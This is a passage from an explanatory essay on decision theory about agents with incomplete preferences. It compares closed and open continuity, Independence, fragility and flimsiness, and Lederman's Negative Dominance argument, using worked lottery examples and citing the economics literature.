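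The strong Archimedean axiom makes the same demands for every third option. An agent without gaps therefore satisfies the Archimedean condition automatically but may violate the strong axiom. The agent that considers money only to break ties in the probability of death is an example. But that agent also violates closed continuity, and the Archimedean condition and the strong axiom are equivalent when closed continuity and semi-transitivity hold.

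To see why, suppose that a mixture m is better than y, but that some mixtures arbitrarily close to m on the same line are not. No mixture close enough to m can be worse than y or indifferent to it, because closed continuity would then make m at most as good as y. So the mixtures near m that aren't better than y have gaps with it. By closed continuity, the mixtures that have gaps with y form open stretches of the line. If such a stretch is close enough to m, the mixture m′ at its end nearest m has no gap with y and is not at most as good as y, so m′ ≻ y. But moving any distance from m′ into the stretch produces a gap, which the Archimedean condition forbids. So all mixtures close enough to m are better than y.

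The options can be lotteries or something more general, because the usual rules for calculating with mixtures need to hold only up to indifference. For example, a coin toss that leads to another coin toss may count as a different option from a single lottery with the same final probabilities, as long as the agent is indifferent between them. Real people may not meet this requirement. Camerer and Ho found fewer systematic violations of betweenness when they presented mixtures in two stages, which they attribute to people not treating two-stage and single-stage presentations as equivalent.

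The proof is Schmeidler's, confined to one line at a time. Suppose x ≻ y, and let z be any other option. By the reasoning of Step 1, which needs only semi-transitivity, the weights at which a mixture of x and z is better than y or worse than x form a set that is both open and closed. The set includes the weight that gives x for certain, so it includes every weight from 0 to 1. So z is better than y or worse than x, which is the covering property. (Galaabaatar and colleagues reach it by a longer construction.)

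Suppose there is a gap between u and v. As in Step 2, the covering property implies that some option is better than both or worse than both. Say that x is better than both, and collect the mixtures on the line from x to u that are better than both u and v. Replacing "better than" with "at least as good as" adds no mixtures. If a mixture were indifferent to v and better than u, v would be better than u by semi-transitivity. If it were indifferent to both, u and v would be indifferent to each other, because indifference is transitive. Both conclusions contradict the gap. The same argument applies with u and v exchanged. The set of weights on these mixtures is therefore both open and closed. This is a contradiction, because the set includes the weight that gives x but not the one that gives u. Full transitivity then follows from completeness and the covering property, as it did for Sonnenschein.

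### What Independence still contributes

Without Independence, the agent has complete preferences but needn't maximize expected utility. For example, an agent could rank monetary lotteries by their average payoff minus half the standard deviation. This ranking satisfies every assumption of the theorem, but it violates Independence and even betweenness, because mixing two lotteries with different averages adds risk.

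One of the implications in Dubra's theorem also depends on Independence, namely that an agent with complete preferences who satisfies the strong Archimedean axiom also satisfies closed continuity. Galaabaatar and colleagues give a counterexample without Independence. With two prizes, a lottery can be described by the probability of winning the first. The agent is indifferent between all rational probabilities and between all irrational ones, but prefers any rational probability to any irrational one. The strong axiom requires only that some mixture preserve the preference, and one always does because every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. Closed continuity fails because a sequence of rational numbers can have an irrational limit. Independence excludes such examples because it implies that if a preference still holds after mixing in a small chance of another option,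 it also holds for every smaller chance.

Finally, Independence or betweenness can partly replace transitivity. Either axiom implies that if x ∼ y, the agent is indifferent between all mixtures of x and y. Galaabaatar and colleagues show that, for ordinary lotteries, this property can replace semi-transitivity in their theorem. Suppose x ∼ y and y ≻ z, and consider the line from y to x. Every mixture on it is indifferent to y, so none is indifferent to z, because indifference is transitive. The mixtures that are better than z and those that aren't then form two disjoint open parts of the line. A line can't be divided into two such parts unless one is empty, so since y is better than z, every mixture on the line is too, including x.

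### How much transitivity the theorem needs

A designer can't make room for gaps just by weakening full transitivity to semi-transitivity plus transitive indifference. As in Eilenberg's case, the theorem needs no assumption about transitivity if the agent is never indifferent between different options. But Galaabaatar and colleagues show that the options must then correspond to an interval of numbers, ranked by size in one direction or the other.

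Transitive indifference is necessary in general. Suppose the options are the real numbers, and an agent prefers larger numbers to smaller ones except when both are between 0 and 1, inclusive. Within that range, the agent is indifferent between each endpoint and every other number, but has a gap between any two different numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Both continuity conditions hold. For instance, the options at least as good as 0.3 are 0, 0.3 and every number from 1 up, which form a closed set, and the strictly better ones are the numbers above 1, which form an open set. Semi-transitivity holds too. Only the transitivity of indifference fails, because 0.3 ∼ 0 and 0 ∼ 0.6, but there is a gap between 0.3 and 0.6.

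This gap fails the small-improvement test because anything better than 0.3 is greater than 1, and so is also better than 0.6. Because of the covering property, an agent that satisfies both kinds of continuity on a connected set can have gaps that survive an improvement only if it violates semi-transitivity.

### Preferring only differences greater than one

The following relation on the real numbers has such gaps. The agent

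- strictly prefers x to y if x is greater than y + 1;
- is indifferent between x and y if they are equal or exactly 1 apart;
- has a gap between them otherwise.

The agent has a gap between 0 and 0.75. It prefers 1.5 to 0 but also has a gap between 1.5 and 0.75, so improving 0 to 1.5 does not remove the gap with 0.75.

For the option 0, the sets in the continuity conditions are these:

| Set | Members | |
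|---|---|---|
| Weak upper set | −1, 0 and every number from 1 up | closed |
| Weak lower set | 1, 0 and every number from −1 down | closed |
| Strict upper set | every number above 1 | open |
| Strict lower set | every number below −1 | open |

The sets for any other option have the same form, shifted along the line. So the relation satisfies both continuity conditions on a connected set. It is also reflexive and nontrivial.

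It violates both of the remaining assumptions. Indifference isn't transitive, because 0 ∼ 1 and 1 ∼ 2, but 2 ≻ 0. Semi-transitivity fails because 1.5 ≻ 0 and 0 ∼ 1, but there is a gap between 1.5 and 1. Strict preference is still transitive, because if x exceeds y by more than 1 and y exceeds z by more than 1, then x exceeds z by more than 2. The agent therefore never has a cycle of strict preferences.

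Part of this relation is plausible, since someone who can judge options only roughly might prefer one to another only when the difference is large enough. But the indifference is hard to believe. If the numbers are salaries in thousands of dollars, the agent can't compare $50,999 with $50,000, is indifferent between $51,000 and $50,000, and prefers $51,001 to $50,000. Nothing about a difference of exactly $1,000 makes two salaries equally good. The agent is indifferent there only because the two continuity conditions require indifference on the border between strict preference and gaps.

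The agent's preferences become fully transitive if we change how it treats a difference of exactly 1 in either of two ways. If it strictly prefers the larger number, closed continuity still holds but open continuity fails. If it has a gap there, open continuity still holds but closed continuity fails. Needing a minimum difference before forming a preference therefore doesn't by itself make the agent intransitive. It becomes intransitive only when it must satisfy both continuity conditions.

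The intransitivity also means that an agent could make a series of trades that leaves it with something strictly worse than what it had at the start. An agent with 2 might accept 1 in exchange, since it is indifferent between them, and then accept 0 for the same reason. So the example proves that the transitivity assumptions matter, but it isn't an attractive model of an agent with gaps.

### Lederman's argument against Independence

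*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives another reason to question Independence, unrelated to continuity. Lederman argues that Independence conflicts with a principle he calls Negative Dominance: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. Any reasonable theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle.

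Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, illustrates the conflict with Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and always wants more of either. She is neutral about risk, and an extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her however many she has, at least for small numbers. But she has a gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Suppose we offer to toss a coin to decide which of these trades she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, so it seems she should prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has. But she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has, so by Negative Dominance she can't prefer the coin toss.

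One could respond that average gains are simply the wrong guide when prizes differ in several ways. The average doesn't record that Mira gets more of one thing only by losing some of the other. But Lederman shows that Independence leads to the same preference even if we use averages only for gambles in which a single good varies. Consider a game in which Mira rolls a four-sided die:

| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
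|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

In the original game, rolls 1 and 2 form a fair gamble on matchsticks, and rolls 3 and 4 form a fair gamble on marbles. Mira is indifferent between each gamble and what she has, so by Independence she is indifferent between the whole game and what she has. Two of the prizes are better in the improved game, so she prefers it to what she has.

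We can now pair the rolls differently. In the improved game, she gains four marbles on both rolls 2 and 3, and loses an average of two matchsticks. On both rolls 1 and 4, she gains four matchsticks, and loses an average of two marbles. Only one good varies within each pair, so she is indifferent between the pair and its average. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved game and the coin toss between the two trades. She must therefore prefer the coin toss to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

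The conflict arises even if Mira isn't neutral about risk. Lederman proves versions for agents who are averse to risk or value additional marbles less and less. Another version allows a gamble on one good to be incomparable with its own average, so it doesn't assume closed continuity. None of these versions uses an Archimedean axiom. But some assumption about gambles on a single good is necessary. Lederman shows that an agent can satisfy Independence and Negative Dominance if it prefers one lottery to another only when the first has at least as much expected utility on every utility function that never decreases with more of either good. Such an agent has so many gaps that it can't compare a fair gamble on four matchsticks with keeping what it has.

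Defenders of Independence can reject Negative Dominance, as users of unanimity preferences implicitly do. Repetition gives this response some support. If Mira played the coin-toss game 100 times, she would have about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more marbles and more matchsticks. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the series of 100 games but not a single game. But if she plays once, she will receive only one of the prizes, and it is hard to explain why she would want to play for prizes she doesn't prefer.

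*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* criticizes a similar appeal to final outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the legal career A and which the musical career B, and we then add a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent may have a gap between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives the same chances of better prizes, so the paper argues that the agent must prefer it. This argument doesn't refute Lederman's principle, Negative Dominance, which allows the preference because A with a dollar is better than A without one. But it does weaken the general idea that a preference between gambles requires a preference between the prizes they give in some state of the world.

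Others might conclude that the gaps themselves are irrational. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) develops this response for value rather than preference. It shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with several forms of incompleteness given Personal Good, the principle that what is better for each person determines what is better overall. But the paper also gives reason for caution, since the two principles conflict even without gaps when there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population size, so they can't both be true without exception.

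Lederman explores giving up Independence instead. In his theory, an agent values a lottery at its average if all its prizes are comparable with each other, and always prefers stochastically dominant lotteries. He proves that these principles are consistent with Negative Dominance for an agent that never compares two bundles when one contains more marbles and the other more matchsticks. Independence fails because the agent is indifferent between each half of the original die game and what it has, but need not be indifferent between the whole game and what it has. Lederman concedes that this failure needs a new justification, since it doesn't come from the concern for security that people usually cite to explain Allais's choices.

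According to Lederman, the theory is also compatible with closed continuity. Since it keeps transitivity too, the theorem of Galaabaatar and colleagues implies that it violates open continuity. For example, the agent prefers gaining a matchstick to keeping what it has. Suppose a gamble almost always yields the matchstick but has a tiny chance of losing a marble instead. The two prizes are comparable, so the agent values the gamble at its average, which is slightly less than one matchstick gained and a tiny fraction of a marble lost. However small that fraction is, the agent has a gap between the gamble and what it has.

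## Gaps that survive when one continuity axiom is dropped

Giving up Independence does not make gaps possible, so an agent with transitive preferences, some gaps and at least one strict preference has to violate closed or open continuity. The three careers can illustrate both violations with two agents who use the same utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and disagree only about lotteries that tie on exactly one of them.

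### Keeping closed continuity

The unanimity preference over the three careers satisfies closed continuity, and two lotteries from the discussion of maximal domains show the drawback. Let x, with utilities (1.5, 2.25), be a 75% chance of A+ and a 25% chance of B. Let y, with utilities (1.5, 1), be a fair coin toss between A and B. The agent prefers x to y, although they tie on u₁.

Mixing x with a 1% chance of A gives a lottery with expected utilities (1.485, 2.2475). This lottery is still far better than y on u₂, but it is worse by 0.015 on u₁, so there is a gap between them. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of A would create a gap.

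The preference for A+ over A is much more robust. Mixing A+ with a chance ε of B gives expected utilities of (1 + 2ε, 3 − 3ε), compared with (0, 2) for A, so the agent prefers the mixture to A for every ε up to and including one third.

We can work out how much mixing a preference survives. Suppose p is better than q, and r is worse than p on some utility function u. Writing u(p) for the expected utility of p, the advantage of p over q on u is used up when the chance of r reaches

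[u(p) − u(q)] / [u(p) − u(r)].

For A+, A and B, this is one third on u₂. For x, y and A, it is zero on u₁, because x and y tie on that function. So if an agent has finitely many utility functions, an arbitrarily small chance of another outcome can destroy a preference only when the two lotteries tie on at least one function.

Two lotteries picked at random from the triangle almost certainly don't tie on either function. Ties may be more common in practice, though, because a utility function can give no weight to some features of an option. If u₂ gives weight to a nicer office and u₁ doesn't, then two jobs that differ only in their offices tie on u₁.

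We could make the preference for x over y survive a small chance of A by changing the utility functions. Let v₁ = u₁ + 0.1u₂ and v₂ = u₂ + 0.1u₁, so that each function gives some weight to what the other measures. Then x is better than y by 0.125 on v₁, and the agent still prefers x when we mix in a 1% chance of A. When the chance of A reaches about 8.2%, the mixture ties with y on v₁ but is better on v₂, so the agent still strictly prefers it. Any further increase creates a gap. Changing the functions moves the border between preferences and gaps, but the agent still has a strict preference at the border.

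### Fragile preferences

Galaabaatar and colleagues call a relation fragile if it has a strict preference between a mixture and some other option, and arbitrarily small changes to the mixture's weights lead to whole intervals of weights at which there is a gap. They credit the idea to Gerasimou's *On continuity of incomplete preferences* (2013), which studied it for general sets of options. They prove, without assuming Independence, that every preorder with closed continuity for mixtures is fragile if it has gaps and at least one strict preference.

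The proof uses the completeness theorem, which implies that open continuity must fail along some line. So some mixture m on that line is, say, better than z, while some mixtures arbitrarily close to m are not. If mixtures arbitrarily close to m were at most as good as z, closed continuity would make m at most as good as z too. So mixtures close enough to m that aren't better than z must have a gap with z. Closed continuity also implies that the weights at which there is a gap form an open set, so each lies in an interval of such weights.

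This argument also shows that, under closed continuity, a small enough change can make two options incomparable but can't reverse a preference. If the agent prefers x to y, adding a small enough chance of A won't make it prefer y to x.

Agents differ in how many of their preferences are fragile in this way. With u₁ and u₂, only preferences between lotteries that tie on one function are fragile, but every strict preference is fragile for the agent that compares two lotteries only if they give the same chance of music. Galaabaatar and colleagues describe a simpler case without Independence, in which someone prefers one prize for certain to another for certain but can't compare any other two different lotteries, so her only strict preference doesn't survive any mixing.

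A preference can be this delicate even without a tie if there are infinitely many utility functions. Suppose the prizes are ten dollars, five dollars and death, and for every whole number n ≥ 1 the agent has a utility function that gives them the values 1, 0 and −n. Ten dollars is better than five by 1 on every function. But if we add a chance ε of death to the ten dollars, the difference on the nth function becomes 1 − ε − nε, which is negative for large n. So even arbitrarily small chances of death open a gap, because the agent puts no limit on how bad death might be.

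*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) explains why one of these two problems must arise. Suppose a preference has gaps and at least one strict preference, and a set of continuous utility functions represents it by the unanimity rule. Then either some function assigns equal utility to two lotteries when the agent strictly prefers one to the other, or the set of functions isn't compact. Evren derives this result from Schmeidler's theorem. If the set were compact and there were no such ties, the preference would satisfy both open and closed continuity, and so it would be complete. In the example with death, the set isn't compact because its values for death have no lower bound.

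### When both options change

Closed continuity requires upper and lower sets to be closed, which means holding one option fixed while the other varies. A stronger condition, that the relation have a closed graph, lets both vary. It requires that if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≿ q.

Strict preference has a corresponding pair of conditions. Its graph is open if p ≻ q implies p′ ≻ q′ for all p′ close enough to p and all q′ close enough to q. Gerasimou notes that all four conditions are equivalent for complete preferences, but that the graph conditions are stronger without completeness.

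*(Hemi)Continuity of Additive Preference Preorders* (Gerasimou, 2015) gives an example with lotteries over three prizes. Call two lotteries mirror images if swapping the chances of the first and third prizes turns one into the other. The agent prefers a lottery to its mirror image if the lottery gives the third prize a probability above two thirds, and compares no other pair of different lotteries. So it prefers chances of 10%, 20% and 70% to chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. Each weak upper or lower set contains at most two lotteries, so it is closed. But as the chance of the third prize falls towards two thirds, and the mirror image changes with it, the agent prefers the lottery to its mirror image at every step but cannot compare them at the limit.

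This agent violates Independence. Gerasimou proves that the two closed conditions are equivalent on a large class of vector spaces if adding the same vector to both options never changes the preference between them. Similar reasoning works for lotteries over finitely many prizes. If pₙ → p, qₙ → q and pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, then the differences pₙ − qₙ are favourable directions that converge to p − q. Under Independence and closed continuity, the set of favourable directions is closed, so p − q is favourable and p ≿ q.

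For strict preference, Evren gives an even simpler argument. Suppose p ≻ q, and let m be the half-and-half mixture of the two. By Independence, p ≻ m and m ≻ q. Open continuity implies that every lottery close enough to p is better than m, and that m is better than every lottery close enough to q. By transitivity, every lottery close enough to p is better than every lottery close enough to q. Under Independence, therefore, whether continuity is imposed on graphs or on upper and lower sets makes no difference to how much room there is for gaps.

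### Keeping open continuity

The agent satisfies open continuity instead if it prefers one lottery to another only when both u₁ and u₂ are strictly higher, and has a gap between every other pair of different lotteries.

The agent no longer prefers x to y, because they tie on u₁. But consider the lottery 0.8x + 0.2B, which has expected utilities (1.8, 1.8). If we mix x with a chance t of this lottery, the expected utilities are

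(1.5 + 0.3t, 2.25 − 0.45t).

For every positive t, both numbers are higher than the expected utilities of y, which are (1.5, 1). So the agent prefers all these mixtures to y, including those arbitrarily close to x, but has a gap between x and y, which violates closed continuity.

Galaabaatar and colleagues call a relation flimsy if it has a gap between a mixture and some other option, although arbitrarily small changes to the weights can make the two comparable. They borrow the idea from Khan and Uyanık, and they prove a result that matches the one about fragility. Suppose a preorder has gaps, at least one strict preference, and open continuity for lotteries (the strong Archimedean axiom). Then it is flimsy, provided that it meets one more condition. As we move along any line of mixtures, the weights at which the mixture is at least as good as a given option must form finitely many intervals,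 and so must the weights at which it is at most as good. (An interval may consist of a single point.)

Suppose the relation is not flimsy, so that the weights at which there is a gap always form an open set. Take an interval of weights at which a mixture is at least as good as z, and suppose it excludes one of its endpoints. The mixture at that endpoint can't have a gap with z, because nearby mixtures inside the interval would then have gaps with z too. So it must be worse than z. By the strong Archimedean axiom, it remains worse after we mix in a small enough share of a lottery from inside the interval. But this new mixture also lies inside the interval, so it must be at least as good as z, which is a contradiction. Every such interval therefore includes its endpoints. A union of finitely many closed intervals is closed, so closed continuity holds and the preference must be complete.

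The extra condition matters in the last step because the union of infinitely many closed intervals needn't be closed. For instance, the agent that prefers every rational probability to every irrational one has no gaps, so it isn't flimsy. It satisfies the strong Archimedean axiom but violates closed continuity. Under Independence, the condition always holds because the weights in question form at most one interval.

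Fragility and flimsiness are defects with the same source. If an agent has both strict preferences and gaps, some pairs of options lie on the border between them. Together, the two continuity axioms require the agent to be indifferent between the options in each such pair. In the career example, an agent with only closed continuity has strict preferences on the border, and an agent with only open continuity has gaps there. The two agents agree about every other pair of lotteries.

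### What difference the border makes to choices

An agent that demands strict gains on every utility function can fail to prefer an obvious improvement. Suppose two legal jobs pay the same salary, but one has a nicer office, and u₁ does not depend on the office. An agent with closed continuity prefers the job with the nicer office. An agent with open continuity cannot compare the two jobs and might choose the one with the worse office, although neither utility function assigns it a higher value. Evren accepts that this is a normative disadvantage, but considers it acceptable if a model is meant to analyse behaviour rather than to say how people ought to choose.

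Open continuity makes the agent's possible choices much easier to calculate. An option is permissible if the agent doesn't strictly prefer any other available option to it. Evren shows that if the available lotteries form a convex set, a lottery is permissible for the agent with open continuity exactly when it maximizes some weighted average of the agent's utility functions, where some of the weights may be zero. An economist can therefore find all permissible choices by solving ordinary maximization problems, one for each set of weights.

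With closed continuity, this method gives wrong answers whether or not we allow zero weights. Suppose the agent can choose x, y or any mixture of the two. If all the weight is on u₁, every one of these lotteries is a maximum, including y, even though the agent prefers x to y. Now suppose we require both weights to be positive, and the available lotteries form a disc when we plot their expected utilities. The lottery with the highest u₁ is permissible, because no other lottery in the disc is as good on u₁. But it doesn't maximize any average with positive weight on u₂, because a small move along the edge of the disc gains more on u₂ than it loses on u₁. (Aumann had shown that this second problem can't arise if the set consists of finitely many lotteries and their mixtures.)

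Evren compares the agent with open continuity to a person with several possible selves, any of whom might make the decision, and each of whom has its own utility function. A self with utility function u₁ could choose y even when x is available, so we can't say that the person as a whole prefers x. He compares the agent with closed continuity to a coalition that follows the Pareto rule, which ranks x above y if someone gains and nobody loses.

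Open continuity also makes permissible choices more stable. Suppose an agent with closed continuity chooses between y and a lottery that gives A with a small chance and x otherwise. However small the chance of A, there is a gap between the two options, so y is permissible. But when the chance falls to zero, the agent prefers x to y, so y is no longer permissible. This can't happen under open continuity, because if x were better than y, all lotteries close enough to x would be better than y too.

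Under the standard conditions of Berge's Maximum Theorem, if preferences are complete and continuous, a limit of optimal choices is optimal in the limiting problem. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) extends this theorem to agents whose preferences have gaps. One version covers convex sets of options and a fixed preference. Another adds a continuity assumption about the domains within which an agent can compare options.

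Demanding strict gains also creates a discontinuity. Choosing y is not permissible when the alternative is x with a tiny chance of 0.8x + 0.2B mixed in, but is permissible when the alternative is x itself. This discontinuity is less unusual, however. Someone who prefers more money to less can't choose ten dollars over eleven, or over ten dollars and one cent, but may choose it over another ten dollars.

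### Giving up both axioms

An agent could also violate both axioms, like the earlier agent that looks at money only to break ties in the probability of death. If such an agent breaks ties with the unanimity preference over careers instead, it has a gap between law and music whenever they carry the same risk of death.

A pay rise for the lawyer doesn't close the agent's gap between law and music, but the slightest reduction in the risk of death does. Violating both axioms doesn't avoid the problems on the border. The preference for x over y is still fragile because neither lottery includes a chance of death, and the relation is also flimsy because of the gap between law and music at equal risk.

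Aumann thought a theory should be able to cover cases like this. In a footnote that Galaabaatar and colleagues quote, he called the Archimedean principle "very compelling" but added that a lexicographic order, which uses a second consideration only to break ties in the first, might sometimes be the most convenient model.

His own weaker condition still excludes this agent. It requires that if every mixture of p and q with some chance of p is better than r, then r is not better than q. Let p be law with no risk of death, q law with a 1% risk, and r better-paid law with a 1% risk. Every mixture of p and q with some chance of p carries a risk below 1%, so the agent prefers it to r. But the agent also prefers r to q, because r pays more at the same risk.

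Aumann's condition therefore allows a preference to turn into a gap at a limit, but not into the opposite preference. Closed continuity implies this condition. Open continuity does too, because if r were better than q, it would also be better than mixtures close to q.

A preference can satisfy Aumann's condition without satisfying either of the stronger axioms. Suppose an agent prefers one lottery to another when u₂ is strictly higher and u₁ is at least as high. It then prefers x to y, but adding any chance of A to x creates a gap, so open continuity fails. Closed continuity fails too. If A+ is mixed with a chance of B below one third, the mixture is better than A on both functions, so the agent prefers it. At exactly one third, the mixture ties with A on u₂, which leaves a gap. Aumann's condition still holds because a limit of lotteries with higher u₂ can't have lower u₂, so the agent never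 reverses a preference abruptly.

### What the main models assume

Economists have built models with each axiom. Truman Bewley's 1986 model of people who are unsure of the probabilities of events uses open continuity. So does Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's 2008 model, which uses intervals of utility to represent preferences over lotteries. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) used closed continuity. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) also uses closed continuity, and allows both probabilities and utilities to be imprecise. The table also includes Evren's and Aumann's models.

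| Model | Axiom kept | What the model uses to describe preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley | open continuity | strictly higher expected value under every probability distribution in a set |
| Manzini and Mariotti | open continuity | intervals of utility |
| Evren | open continuity | strictly higher expected utility on every function in a compact set |
| Shapley and Baucells | closed continuity | at least as high expected utility on every function in a set |
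| Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok | closed continuity | at least as high expected utility on every function in a set |
| Nau | closed continuity | at least as high expected utility on every function in a set, where utility may depend on the state of the world |
| Aumann | neither, only the weaker condition | a single utility function that respects strict preferences and indifference but doesn't show where the gaps are |

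According to Evren, Bewley's approach proved especially useful in applications, but later theoretical work moved towards closed continuity. Manzini and Mariotti assume an axiom about gaps which implies that if there is a gap between each pair of three lotteries, a coin toss between two of them is never better than the third. The unanimity preference over careers allows such a coin toss to be better. There is a gap between each pair of A+, B and y, but a coin toss between A+ and B has expected utilities (2, 1.5), so it is better than y, which has (1.5, 1).

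Galaabaatar and colleagues point out that their flimsiness result doesn't strictly apply to models that take only strict preference as basic, such as Bewley's and Manzini and Mariotti's, although they think it could be adapted. They include Evren's model in this group. But his main theorem starts from a weak preference, and his assumptions include Independence and open continuity, so any incomplete preference it covers is flimsy.

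### Which axiom should an agent satisfy?

McCarthy and Mikkola agree with Aumann that the two axioms are about equally plausible in the abstract, and cite Manzini and Mariotti for the same view. They conclude that an argument for either axiom must depend on what the preferences represent.

Closed continuity seems more appropriate if an agent has several utility functions because it isn't sure of its own tastes. Option x is as good as y if u₁ is the right function, and better if u₂ is. The same is true of a committee that has to act for its members. But an observer who wants to know what an agent might choose has a reason to use open continuity. If the agent will act on either u₁ or u₂, and nobody knows which, the agent might choose y even when x is available.

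Imprecise beliefs raise the same question. Suppose somebody is offered a free ticket that pays out if a certain event occurs, and she takes seriously every probability from 0 to 10% for that event. If the probability is 0, the ticket is worth nothing. An agent with closed continuity still prefers having the ticket. An agent who requires a strict gain under every probability has a gap between having the ticket and not having it. Taking the ticket seems much more sensible.

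McCarthy and Mikkola also suggest more pragmatic responses. A theorist could choose the axiom that gives the more convenient theorems, which is largely Evren's case for open continuity, or develop a theory for each axiom and see which conclusions depend on the choice. For agents like the two in the career example, conclusions that don't involve ties should be the same under both axioms. Another response is to change the usual relationship between strict and weak preference, so that the two continuity axioms no longer apply to the same relation.

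### Is the theorem an argument for completeness?

If both axioms are plausible, one might accept both and conclude that a rational agent has no gaps in their preferences. McCarthy and Mikkola mention this as a possible new argument for completeness and compare it to an argument John Broome made in a different context. They add that the result could instead be an argument against Independence, although rejecting Independence wouldn't by itself allow gaps.

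The argument for completeness has some force. The belief that no difference in value is infinitely more important than another doesn't seem to depend on whether every pair of options is comparable, so it would be odd to accept it only for agents with complete preferences.

Much of the plausibility of the two axioms comes from cases without gaps, where they are equivalent. An example that supports continuity in such a case can't show that an agent with gaps should satisfy both axioms, because it doesn't show that the agent should be indifferent on the border between its preferences and its gaps. The intuitive appeal of either axiom doesn't come from requiring that indifference. To be indifferent between x and y, the agent would have to ignore a large advantage on u₂.

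The objection to infinitely important differences also doesn't require both axioms. For an agent without gaps, if any chance of r, however small, destroys the preference for p over q, then that chance always outweighs or cancels the advantage of p. This needn't be true for an agent with gaps. When a tiny chance of A opens a gap between x and y, it makes x slightly worse on u₁ but doesn't outweigh the advantage of x on u₂, and the agent has no exchange rate between the two functions. Aumann's weaker condition rules out the reversals that make the preference about death and pay so extreme, but still allows many gaps.

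Someone who accepts the argument for completeness could reply that ruling out reversals is not enough. Almost every real option carries a tiny chance of death, and two options rarely carry exactly the same chance. If an agent puts no limit on how bad death might be, it will have a gap between ten dollars and five whenever taking the ten is even slightly more dangerous. It would never choose based on the money in such cases, yet it would still satisfy closed continuity.

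This is a good objection to that agent, but not to gaps in general. Suppose the agent had only finitely many utility functions, and ten dollars were better than five on all of them. It would then prefer the ten dollars even with a difference in risk, provided the difference was small enough, and it could still be unable to choose between law and music.

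## Defining weak and strict preference separately

So far, strict preference has meant weak preference without its converse, and the completeness theorems depend on this definition. Closed continuity constrains ≿ and open continuity constrains ≻, and they conflict on the border only because ≿ determines ≻. But the definition is a convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that preference logic usually takes weak preference as basic "for reasons of convenience".

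If we take strict preference as basic instead, as Bewley did, we have to define weak preference in terms of it. An obvious definition, that x is weakly preferred to y whenever y is not strictly preferred to x, makes every agent's preferences complete, because two options can't each be strictly preferred to the other. It also turns every gap into indifference. Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objects that the usual proof that weak and strict preference are interchangeable relies on a definition that already implies completeness. Completeness itself also needs a new definition when strict preference is basic. Gay and Modica (1988), in *Complete Irreflexive Preferences*, proposed one because Bewley's depended on the topology of the set of options.

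Galaabaatar and Karni (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, use a definition that leaves room for gaps:

x ≿ y if and only if every option strictly preferred to x is also strictly preferred to y.

Weak preference in this sense is always reflexive and transitive. If strict preference is transitive, x ≻ y also implies x ≿ y, since anything better than x is then better than y. For an agent with complete preferences, the definition agrees with the usual one. If x ≿ y and y were strictly preferred to x, y would have to be strictly preferred to itself, which is impossible. So x ≿ y holds only if x is at least as good as y in the ordinary sense.

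### At least as good, but not preferred

The agent strictly prefers one lottery to another exactly when both u₁ and u₂ are strictly higher. The lotteries x and y, with expected utilities (1.5, 2.25) and (1.5, 1), tie on u₁, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer x to y. But any lottery that is higher than x on both functions is also higher than y on both, so x ≿ y. It is not true that y ≿ x, because the lottery 0.8x + 0.2B, with expected utilities (1.8, 1.8), is strictly preferred to y but not to x. Under the usual definitions, having x ≿ y but not y ≿ x would mean that x is strictly preferred to y.

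With only three prizes, however, x ≿ y holds vacuously. No lottery in the triangle beats x on both functions, so the condition on "every option strictly preferred to x" is trivially satisfied. The same is true of A+ and B. Each is therefore weakly preferred to everything, and the agent counts as indifferent between the better-paid legal career and the musical one.

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives an example in which an agent prefers one lottery to another when the first gives a lower chance of each of two prizes. Suppose those prizes are a broken arm and a broken leg, and the third prize is no injury. Nothing is strictly preferred to a guaranteed broken arm, because its chance of a broken leg is already zero. The definition therefore makes a guaranteed broken arm at least as good as no injury.

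Adding a fourth prize that both functions rank above all the others removes this problem from the career example. Let D be a dream job with utilities (4, 4). If p is worse than q on either function, we can mix p with a chance of D so small that the mixture is still worse than q on that function. The mixture is strictly preferred to p but not to q, so p ≿ q fails. Therefore p ≿ q holds exactly when p is at least as high as q on both functions, which is the unanimity rule. A and B are again incomparable, and so are A+ and B.

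The agent is also genuinely indifferent between some lotteries. For example, a lottery with a 7/8 chance of A+ and a 1/8 chance of B has the same expected utilities, (1.25, 2.625), as one with a 5/16 chance of D and an 11/16 chance of A.

### Both kinds of continuity, with gaps

This agent takes its weak preference from the agent with closed continuity and its strict preference from the agent with open continuity. Its weak upper and lower sets are closed and its strict ones are open, but its preferences are still incomplete. Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, showed more generally that under Galaabaatar and Karni's definition, preferences can be incomplete and keep all the continuity properties of complete ones. The definition also separates indifference from incomparability.

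For lotteries over finitely many prizes, closed continuity follows from open continuity and Independence for strict preference. The weak upper set of y excludes an option exactly when some z is strictly preferred to that option but not to y. The excluded options therefore form a union of strict lower sets. These sets are open, so the weak upper set is closed.

For the weak lower set of x, suppose that lotteries qₙ converge to q and that x ≿ qₙ for every n. We need to show that any z with z ≻ x also satisfies z ≻ q. Let m be the half-and-half mixture of z and x. By Independence, z ≻ m and m ≻ x, so m ≻ qₙ for every n. Now write

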